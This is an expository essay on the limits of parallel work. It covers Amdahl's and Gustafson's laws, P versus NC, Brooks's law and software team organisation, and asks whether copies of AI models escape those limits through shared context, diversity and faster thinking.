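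He also explains what σ means by deriving the formula from a standard model of a queue, in which machines run for a while, break down and wait for one repairman. The machines could instead be writers who each work alone for 57 minutes and then need three minutes of the same editor's time. Editing takes three of every 60 minutes of work, so σ is 0.05. If 20 writers all arrive at once, the editor needs an hour to see them all, and the group completes 20 pieces every 117 minutes. That is 10.3 times the output of one writer, which is what Amdahl's law gives for 20 workers.

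So the law describes a worst case, in which everyone queues at the same moment. Gunther says it can be "defeated" by having the requests arrive at different times. Twenty writers with perfectly staggered appointments would complete up to 20 pieces an hour. A twenty-first would add nothing, because the editor can see only 20 people an hour. Staggering brings a team closer to the maximum speedup of 1/σ but cannot raise that maximum.

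### Whether any problem is serial by nature

The serial share of a job can depend on the method used. Greenlaw and colleagues illustrate this with sorting. The obvious way to sort a long list in parallel is to have each processor sort a piece, then merge the sorted pieces two at a time. A single processor does the final merge and has to go through the entire list, so adding processors beyond a modest number helps little.

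A different method avoids the long final merge by assigning one processor to every pair of items and making all the comparisons at once. An item's place in the sorted list depends only on how many other items come before it, and processors can count those by adding numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. For 1,000 items, this takes a million processors, one round of comparisons and about ten rounds of addition.

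Computer scientists have asked whether some such trick exists for every problem that a single processor can solve reasonably fast. To make this precise, let m be the length of the problem when written down. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of m, such as m³. The class NC contains those that a parallel machine can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log m, using a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of m. For an input of a million symbols, log m is about 20 and its square about 400, so NC's time limit is much tighter than P's. Stephen Cook named NC "Nick's Class", after his colleague Nick Pippenger.

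Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do all the processors' work in turn. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but not in NC. They knew of no problem that anyone had proved to be inherently sequential, though theorists have a list of problems they suspect are.

The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem thought to be inherently sequential. The task is to determine a circuit's output from a diagram of its logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) and the values of its inputs. One processor can evaluate the gates in order. Several processors can evaluate all the gates whose inputs are ready at the same time, which is much faster if the circuit is wide and shallow. But in a chain of a million gates, each gate needs the output of the one before it, so extra processors can help only if there is a method that finds the final output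 without following the chain.

In 1975 Richard Ladner showed that the circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning that it belongs to P and that a highly parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation is possible because computers are built from logic gates, so one can unroll any reasonably short computation into a large circuit and ask for its output. Maximum flow (how much a network of pipes can carry) and linear programming, which managers use to allocate resources, are also P-complete. A highly parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P, and P would equal NC.

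Most of the evidence suggests that there is no practical, general way to make sequential computations much faster by running them in parallel. Greenlaw and colleagues report that the best general methods reduce T steps to about T/log T or √T, depending on the type of machine, but require a number of processors that grows exponentially. With a realistic number of processors, the known general methods gain only a constant factor. In 1995, software that automatically rewrote sequential programs for parallel machines typically made them five to ten times as fast. The good parallel methods people had found were often very different from the sequential ones they replaced.

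Whether P equals NC was apparently still an open question in early December 2026, although researchers and AI systems settled several related questions that year. In June, as Aaronson reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026), five researchers found a highly parallel method for pairing off members of two groups who are willing to be matched. Theorists had known such a method since the 1980s, but only for processors that can draw random numbers. The result puts an important problem in NC, but nobody had shown that problem to be P-complete, so the P-complete problems are still suspected of being inherently sequential.

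The autumn's results don't determine how far parallel processors can shorten a computation in P either. OpenAI's October papers include a proof that random numbers add no power to computation with very little memory, a result listed in *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned how long a logic problem called 3-SAT takes to solve, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he calls Anthropic's November proof that two classes of algebraic problems differ the most important complexity result of the year so far. A proof that P and NC differ would also show that some problems in P need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, and *Open problems in complexity theory*, a user-maintained list,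 still treated that as unproved in August 2026.

Many people have looked for highly parallel methods and failed, which is part of the case that P and NC differ, but this has become weaker evidence. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a two-year-old draft that lists such failures among the grounds for thinking certain problems have no substantially faster algorithms. He introduced the draft as dated and said that this was the point. A proof would be more convincing but seems far off. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to the better-known question of whether P equals NP, because a proof that they differ has to rule out every efficient algorithm. A proof that P and NC differ would likewise have to rule out every fast parallel algorithm.

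Even such a proof would not establish what share of a software project or research programme is serial. NC is a demanding standard. A method that always reduced T steps to √T with a practical number of processors would not meet it, but would still cut a million steps to a thousand. P-completeness also concerns a problem's hardest inputs, and the cases that matter in practice may divide well. Greenlaw and colleagues note, for example, that a restricted, two-variable version of linear programming has a highly parallel solution.

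A proof that P equals NC would not remove the limits on real teams either. The theory lets the number of processors grow with the size of the problem, and the usual model assumes they can all read and write a shared memory in almost no time. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair at once would take a trillion processors. A team of only a thousand would need a billion rounds for the comparisons alone, while one processor using an ordinary sequential method needs about 20 million steps. The parallel method shortens the critical path but adds so much work that, for a team of a thousand, the limit becomes W/n, the total work divided by the number of workers.

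## The case that the limits can be moved

In both Amdahl's formula and the pairwise model of communication, the size of the job and the way of working on it are fixed. Some critics accept the arithmetic but think these assumptions are wrong. People who get more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and a manager who gets more programmers can reorganise the work so that fewer of them need to talk to each other.

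### Gustafson's larger problems

In 1985 Alan Karp challenged researchers to make a real scientific program run at least 200 times as fast on a general-purpose parallel computer as on a single processor. A team at Sandia National Laboratories won his $100 prize in 1988 with a 1,024-processor machine. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,021 for a beam stress calculation, 1,020 for a wave simulation and 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow. He put the serial share of these programs at 0.4% to 0.8%. With 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 201 for a serial share of 0.4% and 112 for 0.8%.

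Gustafson's explanation is that Amdahl's formula assumes the problem stays the same size however many processors work on it, and hardly anybody outside academic research works that way. An engineer with a more powerful machine typically simulates a beam in finer detail and waits about as long as before. Loading the program and reading the input take about the same time for a large problem as for a small one, so processors can share nearly all the added work.

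He credits a colleague, E. Barsis, with the formula that follows from this. Let s′ be the share of the parallel machine's running time that goes on serial steps. If the whole run takes one unit of time, n processors spend 1 − s′ of it on work they share. A single processor would need n times as long for that part, so its total would be s′ + n(1 − s′). Dividing by the parallel machine's time, which is 1, gives

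scaled speedup = s′ + n(1 − s′) = n − (n − 1)s′

With 1,024 processors, the speedup is about 1,020 when s′ is 0.4% and 1,016 when it is 0.8%. Each percentage point of serial time lowers the speedup by only about 10. In Amdahl's formula, the first percentage point lowers it from 1,024 to 91.

The three-chapter report can grow in the same way. Suppose the publisher has ten authors and asks for ten times as much drafting, or 320 hours. If the outline and the edit still take 8 hours together, the ten authors finish in 40 hours. One author would take 328 hours, so the speedup is 8.2, compared with about 3.6 for ten authors on the original report.

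The weak point is the edit, because an editor has to read everything the authors write. If editing the longer report takes 40 hours instead of 4, the job takes 76 hours and the speedup falls to 4.8. Gustafson offers the constant serial part as a first approximation that held for his three programs. It could fail even in simulations, because he lists the number of time steps among the things users adjust, and each step has to wait for the one before. Extra processors can share the added work of a finer grid, but they can't run the extra time steps in parallel.

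Nobody ran the largest problems on one processor. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) explain in *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* that the largest wave simulation needed 340 megabytes of memory, while each processor had half a megabyte. They measured how much time the processors lost to messages and waiting, and calculated the speedup from that. If a run takes 10,000 seconds and the average processor loses 40 of them, the machine is 99.6% efficient, so the speedup is 99.6% of 1,024, or 1,020. The method is sensible, but the speedup depends on an estimate of how long one processor with enough memory would have needed.

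### Two measures of the serial share

Gustafson's serial percentage is a share of the running time on many processors, while Amdahl's is a share of the time one processor would need. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, gives an example with ten processors that spend 6 seconds on serial steps and 4 seconds on shared work. Serial steps take 60% of the running time, and with 60% Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. One processor would need 6 + 40 = 46 seconds. Serial steps make up 13% of that, and with 13% Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. The two formulas disagree only if the same percentage is used in both, since Amdahl's gives 1.6 with 60%.

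The conversion is s = s′/(s′ + n(1 − s′)), and putting this s into Amdahl's formula produces Gustafson's. Sandia's serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% become 0.0004% to 0.0008%, for which Amdahl's formula gives the same speedups of 1,020 and 1,016. Shi concludes that there is one law with two formulations, and that Gustafson was wrong to think he had found an exception. But Gustafson's results show that a program's serial share can shrink greatly as the problem grows, so a share measured on a small problem is a poor guide to the share on a large one.

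The Sandia team also tested problems of fixed size, small enough for one processor to run. Gustafson and colleagues found that 1,024 processors solved them 502 to 637 times as fast as one did. The serial share was 0.06% to 0.1%, and with those shares Amdahl's formula gives nearly the same speedups. Even without larger problems, the team more than doubled Karp's target, at a time when many people thought scientific programs had an unavoidable serial share of several percent. The team achieved this partly by rewriting the programs. For example, if every processor needed the same number, it could be quicker for each to calculate it than for one to calculate it and send it to the rest.

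Much of the remaining loss came from coordination. Spreading 400 kilobytes of data over 1,024 processors leaves each with about 50 numbers. The team estimated that a processor would work on these for 6 milliseconds and then spend up to 4 milliseconds exchanging results with its neighbours. On a larger problem, each processor does far more calculation between exchanges, which is another reason larger problems gave better speedups.

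None of this makes a given problem finish sooner. A job that takes one processor two minutes would take 1,024 processors about an eighth of a second if they divided it perfectly. But the Sandia machine needed about two seconds to load all its processors, do even a trivial calculation and return the answer, so the speedup on such a job could not exceed 60. On a larger problem, those two seconds are a smaller share of the running time, but they are no shorter. Gustafson's argument therefore matters to someone who wants a better answer in the same time, while Amdahl's limit still applies to someone who wants the same answer sooner, unless a programmer can reduce the serial steps.

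### Information hiding

Programmers can also change how much they need to tell one another. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how to divide a program into modules, by which he meant areas of responsibility rather than stretches of code. His example is a small indexing program that lists every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. The rotations of "war and peace" are the line itself, "and peace war" and "peace war and".

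Most programmers would make each step a module: input, rotation, sorting and output. These modules all use the same tables in the computer's memory, so the groups writing them have to design the tables together. If somebody later changes how the program stores lines, every module has to change. In Parnas's own design, a single module stores the lines. The other modules call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line five, and their programmers never need to know how it finds the letter. Parnas called this *information hiding*. A module's *interface*, the part other people must know, shrinks to the names of a few functions and the types of their inputs.

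Small interfaces should help with two of the three obstacles. The groups have less to discuss, and they can start separate work much earlier because they have less to agree on first. But Parnas did not time any teams. His main practical evidence is that undergraduates had used the design successfully in a class project, and a good programmer could write the index program in a week or two. He also warned that constant calls between modules could make the finished program slow unless programmers had special tools to combine the modules.

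On Operating System/360, Brooks had let every programmer see everything. "Parnas was right, and I was wrong," Brooks (1995) wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*. He had come to believe that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design. He favored it more for design than for speed, because hidden modules are easier to change and reuse. He also thought that either approach could end in disaster. With information hiding, programmers who can't see behind an interface may misunderstand what it does.

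Narrow interfaces reduce the number of pairs of workers who must coordinate. Twenty workers who all deal with one another form 190 pairs. Suppose a manager splits them into four teams of five, gives each team its own module, and has only the team leads talk across teams. Each team contains 10 pairs and the four leads form another 6, for a total of 46. In the earlier job of 100 worker-days, where each pair spends half a worker-day on coordination, the total work falls from 195 to 123 worker-days. If the twenty share it evenly, they finish in about 6.2 days instead of 9.75.

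The saving depends on dividing the program so that the other 144 pairs, who stop talking, have little left to settle. A new organisation chart alone would not achieve this. If the four leads had to settle everything for those pairs, it would take 72 worker-days, or 18 days per lead, and the project would take far longer than if everybody talked to everybody.

### McConnell's objections

Steve McConnell, then the editor of the magazine *IEEE Software*, had often repeated Brooks's law before deciding it was false, though Brooks still considered it the best rough approximation to the truth in 1995. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) describes a typical project with a 12-month schedule. In month 11 the team admits it will miss the date. The manager adds two people and promises the product for month 14, but it comes out in month 16 with features missing, and the developers blame the manager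 for breaking Brooks's law.

McConnell questions the date used to judge the project late. According to the consultancy Standish Group, the average business system at the time overran its schedule by 120%, so the new date was little more than a guess. Nobody knows when the original team would have finished. This is a good objection to the anecdotes behind Brooks's law, but McConnell also lacks a comparison to support his own view that the newcomers would have helped.

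His argument about tracking is more convincing. He writes that most teams think their project is 90% complete for the last half of its duration. A team that expects to finish in three weeks may need six months. If a newcomer creates 30 worker-days of training and other extra work, adding one is a mistake with three weeks left and a clear gain with six months left. Managers who believe the three-week estimate will therefore turn down a newcomer who would have sped up the project. But a newcomer helps only if there is work to take over, and Brooks thought delays tend to surface during testing, when such work is scarce.

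McConnell also finds Brooks's allowance for training absurd. In the example with the missed milestone, three men have worked for two months, and Brooks assumes newcomers need a month to catch up. McConnell doubts that so little work could take so long to explain. But Brooks's training also covers the project's technology and goals, which take as long to learn in month two as in month ten. Neither man offers measurements of training time.

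McConnell accepts that every project reaches a point after which Brooks's law holds and adding staff does harm, but he argues that this point comes later than people assume. A project with good tracking, documentation and design can add people later than a chaotic one, and its manager can better judge when to stop adding them.

### Meyer and the shortest possible schedule

In *The mythical Brooks law*, a post that also appeared on the Communications of the ACM website, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2017) argues that Brooks's law is valid only as a description of bad project management. He says that adding people without adapting the organisation leads to disaster, but that a good manager sets up ways for the larger team to communicate. However, he also describes a good manager as one to whom Brooks's law does not apply. This definition makes his claim impossible to disprove, because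 any failure would show that the manager was a bad one.

Meyer gives better evidence in a later article, *A theorem of software engineering*, which popularises a result from a 2006 book by McConnell that compares several studies and cost models. Every project has a nominal schedule, which estimation methods give as the best. Spending more, mostly on people, can shorten this schedule by at most about 25%. Meyer calls this the shortest possible schedule theorem, but acknowledges that the result is empirical, not logical.

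A common rule for the nominal schedule is that the duration in months equals a constant times the cube root of the effort in person-months. *The Impossible Region, Revisited*, a page by QSM, which sells estimation tools, gives a constant of 2.5 from a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and 2.0 from QSM's own data on projects completed this century. With Boehm's constant, a job of 64 person-months takes 10 months and an average of 6.4 people. Cutting the schedule by 25% would shorten it to 7.5 months.

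Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, describe COCOMO II, a cost model that its developers calibrated on 161 projects. In this model, shortening the schedule by 25% raises the total effort by 43%, compared with 23% in the 1981 version. The job of 64 person-months would grow to about 92, and finishing it in 7.5 months would take about 12 people, almost double the original staff.

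The 25% limit is less certain than the word "theorem" suggests. It was already a rule of thumb in 1987, when *IEEE Software* printed it in a list that Spinellis reproduces in *10 Productivity Aphorisms*. Symons (2012), in *Exploring Software Project Effort versus Duration Trade-offs*, says that estimation methods base their trade-off between effort and duration mostly on theory or expert judgement. If so, agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among several sets of measurements. In QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, an "impossible" schedule means one that no project of the same size and productivity, among the 4,000 in the company's database, had reported achieving.

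The nominal schedule is an estimate. Yang and colleagues found that 19 of 99 projects whose staff had reported a normal schedule took less than 77% of the time the model predicted. Perhaps these teams worked under heavy pressure and considered it normal, or perhaps the model predicted too long a schedule. Yang and colleagues recommend extending the model to projects with schedule cuts of more than 25%, which implies that such projects exist.

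Even if the figure is right, it only partly supports Meyer. It contradicts Brooks's claim that a manager can't make a workable schedule with more people and fewer months. But it also means no amount of hiring can make a normally staffed project more than a third faster. The limit applies to staffing in general, so it doesn't show what happens when people join a project that is already late.

A company can save much more time by changing what it has to build. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, cite Hewlett-Packard, which reduced its time to market from 48 months to 12 by investing in software components that several products could share. This 75% cut, three times the supposed maximum, came from reducing the new work on each product rather than adding workers, and Hewlett-Packard had to pay for the shared components first.

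### Design before division

Somebody has to find good module boundaries before separate teams can start, and that work is itself hard to divide among many people. Each of Parnas's designs includes the decisions that programmers must make before they can work on modules independently. These decisions are hard to get right even in a tiny program. Parnas later noticed that his own design for the index fixed the order in which one module listed the rotated lines, although the other modules didn't need to know that order, and he called this a design error. Such errors cause a lot of rework in large systems. Boehm and Valerdi report that inadequate work on requirements and architecture leads to a disproportionate amount of it.

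McConnell cites advice from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory to begin with a small senior staff and add people once the early requirements and architecture are mostly complete. The rest of the team has to wait until then. In the example with twenty workers, dividing them into four teams saves 3.6 days. If an architect needs four days to find the boundaries while everyone else is idle, the project finishes later than it would have with all twenty talking to one another. Later projects can avoid some of this wait by reusing the boundaries, since Parnas found that one set served for a compiler and several kinds of interpreter, but the first project still has to wait.

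The wait also makes it harder to apply Gustafson's argument to software teams. His speedups depended on the serial part staying about the same size as the problem grew. That is plausible for loading a program onto a computer but less so for design, because a larger product has more parts whose boundaries somebody must settle. The ten architects of Operating System/360 asked for ten months to do the design.

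## The case that AI instances escape the limits on people

Parnas and McConnell wanted managers to organise people better, but those people still needed training and differed widely in ability. AI instances are unlike people in both respects, so the history of human teams may be a poor guide to them.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compiled an early list of the differences, covering any mind that runs on a computer, including a hypothetical human mind copied into software. Such minds could multiply quickly, pass skills to one another and cooperate without competing interests. A bolder version is *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a company that copies its best engineer, or a whole team that has worked well together, with skills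 and judgement intact, and later merges what the copies have learned. Patel is writing about future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure the essay is roughly right.

### Newcomers who already know the project

Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades of growing up and schooling before doing productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. For a late project, knowledge of the project itself matters more. A new AI instance can start with the same weights (the numbers that hold what a model learned in training) and the same context as an existing instance. That context includes everything the existing instance has read and done on the job.

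This would remove most of the training time in Brooks's argument. If the author's helper at hour 30 were a duplicate of the author, nobody would need the three-hour briefing, and the report would be ready at hour 37 instead of 40. In the earlier team of ten, a newcomer who took 40 worker-days to train and 5 to deal with colleagues had to arrive at least 45 days before the end to help. Without the training, the newcomer could arrive as late as five days before the end.

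But a context has limited room, and a model can become less reliable when its context is long. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives this as one reason to use several instances. An instance that does five independent subtasks in a row carries the text from the first four into the fifth, and any duplicate made at that point would carry it too. To avoid this, a person or an instance has to select what a new instance needs and write it down, as the lead does in Anthropic's agent teams.

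Selecting and writing instructions is a kind of briefing, but the lead can write them once and give them to a hundred instances, which all read them at the same time. Unlike in Brooks's version, the lead's work doesn't grow with the number of newcomers, unless they need different instructions.

### Shared files

Copies start out identical, but after an hour of separate work each has read different things, and they have to exchange what they found. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects this to be much easier than among people, because instances can share code, experiment logs and other machine-readable results. They can all use a changed file immediately, without filing changed pages by hand as the programmers of Operating System/360 did. Sotala adds that people often misunderstand each other because they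 attach different concepts to the same words, which should happen less between copies of one mind.

The pairwise model gives an idea of how much this could help. In the earlier job of 100 worker-days, the best team had 20 members and took 9.75 days. If each pair needs a hundredth as much time to coordinate, the best team has 200 members and takes about one day. Adding more members beyond that still slows the job, and a team of 1,000 would take 2.6 days.

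Instances that can open a shared file must also read it to know what it says. If 100 instances each write ten pages a day, an instance that keeps up with everything has to read 990 pages a day from the others, and those pages take up room in its context. Parnas's advice to hide most of the details therefore applies to AI instances too. Patel speculates that models could bypass text by exchanging their internal numerical representations, and that a central model could absorb what its copies have learned. If that worked well, it would considerably weaken the argument that communication work grows with the number of pairs of instances.

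Copies may also have fewer conflicts of interest. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of large groups tend to leave the common work to others, and suggests that designers could build minds without such self-interest. An instance also wouldn't resign to join a competitor, and long projects like those Corbató described would lose much less knowledge if nobody left.

### The hundredth copy is as good as the first

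When a field grows quickly, employers usually have to hire less able people, so doubling the staff less than doubles the talent. Brooks wanted surgical teams because first-rate programmers were scarce. A company with one first-rate AI programmer can run as many copies of it as its hardware allows.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a chess match to illustrate the difficulty of combining many people's abilities. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" that chose its moves by majority vote. More than 50,000 people voted at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that a team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill to every other member and so made better use of its numbers. He later added that Kasparov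 had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the match weaker evidence that large groups of people work together badly.

However, copying the best player also copies that player's blind spots. Trammell thinks quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with Einstein and Bohr working on it than with a hundred copies of Einstein. If workers tend to make the same mistakes, asking more of them adds little. A standard formula for the number of independent opinions that n workers are worth is

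effective number = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1))

where ρ is the correlation between any two workers' errors. If ρ is 0, every worker counts in full, and if ρ is 1, they all count as one. This is Amdahl's formula with ρ in place of the serial share, so the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation ρ between copies of a small language model that bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. They found a ρ of about 0.7, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, and accuracy stayed about the same for markets of 5 to 40 copies. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have made the copies look more alike than they would on other work.

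Mixing models helps. In the same study, models from different families had a correlation of about 0.4, so ten of them would be worth 2.2 independent forecasters. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones, again with small models. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. According to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), more capable models have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

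How much models have in common also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of models from three companies correlated at 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning task but negatively on a molecular task, where a mixed team would gain much more. Companies can influence ρ too. Begin and colleagues found that a common way of training models on preferred answers raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain.

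Shared errors matter most when several instances attempt or check the same thing. Suppose each instance has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If the chances are independent, at least one of 100 instances will almost certainly solve it. If instead every instance can solve the same tenth of all problems and none can solve the rest, 100 instances do no better than one. Instances that translate different chapters of a novel each add useful work, but they may all mistranslate the same phrase, and another instance that proofreads the result may miss the error.

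### Practice at working together

AI companies could also train instances as a team. In 2025, Anthropic's research tool gave instances fixed roles, such as searching or checking citations, and followed written instructions on how many to start. Epoch AI expected training to replace such rules, with models learning by trial and error how to divide a task and avoid interfering with one another. It thought major announcements were likely within a year or two.

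Each new team of people has to learn to work together, but once a model has learned this skill, every copy has it. This should reduce the effort each pair of workers spends on coordination, and perhaps the number of pairs that need to communicate. Better coordination can't make a task divisible, though, and Epoch AI acknowledged that large gains depend on subtasks that need little shared context. Epoch believed most economically relevant tasks could be divided this way, but called the actual share an open question.

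### More copies or faster copies

None of these differences shortens a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the one before. An instance can shorten such a chain only by thinking faster. Yudkowsky describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also observes that Intel could afford to double its research staff but hasn't done so to get new chips twice as fast. He may be right to infer that Intel's most valuable discoveries have to build on earlier ones, but Brooks's coordination costs could also explain the decision.

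Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than neurons can. By Yudkowsky's figures, a processor in 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ operations one after another in a day, while a neuron firing 100 times a second fires fewer than 10⁷ times. This ten-million-fold difference doesn't carry over to thinking speed, because one operation is far simpler than a thought and a language model needs an enormous number of operations for each word.

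In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. In its example, someone ten times as fast looks up a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. A group has the advantage of varied approaches, but a single fast mind could try those in turn.

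Amdahl's law shows how much difference this makes. Let n copies each run v times as fast as the original worker. If one worker at normal speed needs one unit of time, the team needs

completion time = s/v + (1 − s)/(nv)

The time needed for the divided work depends on total capacity, nv, whether that comes from more copies or faster ones. The time needed for the serial steps depends only on speed, v. The table shows four ways to apply a thousand times one worker's capacity to a 100-hour job that is 10% serial. In the last column, five of the ten serial hours are spent on an experiment that takes the same time however fast the workers think.

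| Copies | Speed of each | Speedup if all the work is thinking | Speedup with a five-hour experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 92 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 526 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 |

If the job is all thinking, 100 copies running at ten times normal speed finish in less than a ninth of the time that 1,000 copies take at normal speed. The smaller group also has only 4,950 pairs of copies, compared with 499,500, so it should spend far less time coordinating. The table does not include coordination time.

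Hardware may not allow such an even trade. Sotala noted in 2012 that computers were gaining power mainly by doing more things at once, and Yudkowsky wrote a year later that serial speeds had barely risen since 2004. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so extra chips can speed up a single instance only so far. But faster copies can be worth using even if they need disproportionately more hardware. Suppose making a copy ten times faster takes a hundred times the hardware. The hardware for 1,000 ordinary copies then supports only ten fast ones, but these still give a speedup of 53 on the job that is all thinking. On unrelated jobs, the fast copies would have only a tenth of the ordinary copies' total throughput, so a company with many small tasks would choose the slow copies.

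The last column of the table shows a more serious problem for the argument. If the job includes a five-hour experiment, faster thinking cannot raise the speedup above 20. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he also points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that people's thinking, rather than equipment, is the bottleneck in most fields. That is good evidence about researchers who think at human speed. If researchers thought ten times faster, the same equipment could easily become the bottleneck, although its owners would then have more reason to improve it.

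Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that if an AI company with fewer researchers and much less time to think would make much less progress, even with the same total computing power, then one with many fast automated researchers should make much more. The two cases need not be symmetrical. In the example with the experiment, 100 copies take 10.9 hours at normal speed. Making them ten times slower lengthens the job almost sixfold, to 64 hours, but making them ten times faster only about halves it, to 5.6 hours. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five AI researchers considered a similar scenario in 2024, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate in that scenario, so the copies could also have ended up waiting for results.

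Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would remain a major source of AI progress. He expected more from better algorithms, which could reduce the number of sequential steps a thought requires.

### Experiments that could tell the views apart

An experimenter could compare three teams on the same half-finished project. One would gain instances with a copy of the lead's full context, another would gain instances with a short written briefing, and the third would get no help. If copying the context removes the need for training, adding copies should help until shortly before the end. If copies added much earlier still delay the project, the cause must be dividing and merging the work, or contexts too full to be useful.

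Another test is to vary team size on a fixed task. Amdahl's law predicts that completion time levels off as instances are added, while in Brooks's fourth curve it eventually rises. If AI instances largely escape coordination overhead, any rise should begin at a much larger team size than it does for people, and at a larger size still if the instances are trained together. The teams would need hundreds of members, since overhead that grows with the number of pairs can be hard to detect in small teams. Trammell proposes a related experiment, in which growing populations of agents spend a fixed period making a small language model more efficient to train. Replacing half the copies with different models of similar ability would show how much shared errors matter.

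A researcher can test the effect of speed without a faster model by adding a delay before each response. If halving the speed of every instance doubles the completion time, the job consists entirely of thinking, and faster instances would shorten it in proportion. In the example with the experiment, halving the speed of 100 instances would lengthen the job from 10.9 hours to 16.8, rather than doubling it to 21.8, because five of those hours don't depend on how fast the instances think.

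## Does adding people to late projects delay them?

A direct test of Brooks's law on human teams would add people to a randomly chosen half of a set of late projects. Companies have little reason to agree to this. Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, wrote that controlled experiments in software engineering had proved too costly and slow, and that it can be extremely hard to isolate the effect of one factor in a large project. The evidence comes instead from records of past projects, in which managers chose which projects got more people, and from simulations, whose results depend on the researchers' assumptions.

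### Why late projects are hard to compare

Managers add people to projects that are already in trouble. Suppose extra staff always make a project finish one month sooner, and managers add them only to projects heading for a six-month delay. Those projects finish five months late, while projects heading for a two-month delay get no extra staff and finish two months late. Someone comparing the two groups might blame the added staff for the three-month difference, even though they shortened the delay on every project they joined.

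The bias can also run the other way. A manager with few people to spare may send them to the project that looks easiest to rescue rather than to a hopeless one, which makes the newcomers look more useful than they were.

Comparing only late projects with one another removes part of the problem. McConnell cites a British study of "runaway" projects, meaning those more than 30% over schedule or budget, in which about half the managers tried to regain control by adding staff. Comparing their projects with the other half may not isolate the effect of adding staff, because the managers presumably based their choice on things that also affect when a project finishes, such as how much work was left and whether anyone could divide it. McConnell also reports that more than half of the late projects in the Standish Group's survey dropped significant functions. A project that drops a third of its features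 may well finish before one that adds people and builds everything.

Abdel-Hamid describes a NASA project, DE-A, that shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. In DE-A, the Goddard Space Flight Center was writing software to process a satellite's data and control its orientation.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions delivered | 16,000 | 24,400 |
| Working days | 320 | 380 |
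| Man-days of effort | 1,100 | 2,200 |

The job grew as the project went on, but for most of the design and coding the managers added people instead of extending the schedule. NASA wanted the software finished and frozen 90 days before launch. As that deadline approached, the managers went on what Abdel-Hamid calls a hiring binge, when Brooks would have advised against adding people.

DE-A finished 60 days after its planned date, but the plan was for a much smaller system. At the planned pace of 50 instructions a day, the final 24,400 instructions would have taken 488 days, which makes the project 108 days early. The 1981 version of the COCOMO cost model gives 237 days for a system of that size, which makes it 143 days late. Testing Brooks's law would require knowing when DE-A would have finished without the late hires, and the project's records don't show that. The team also produced 24%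 fewer instructions per man-day than planned, which could be explained by time spent training newcomers or by an optimistic plan.

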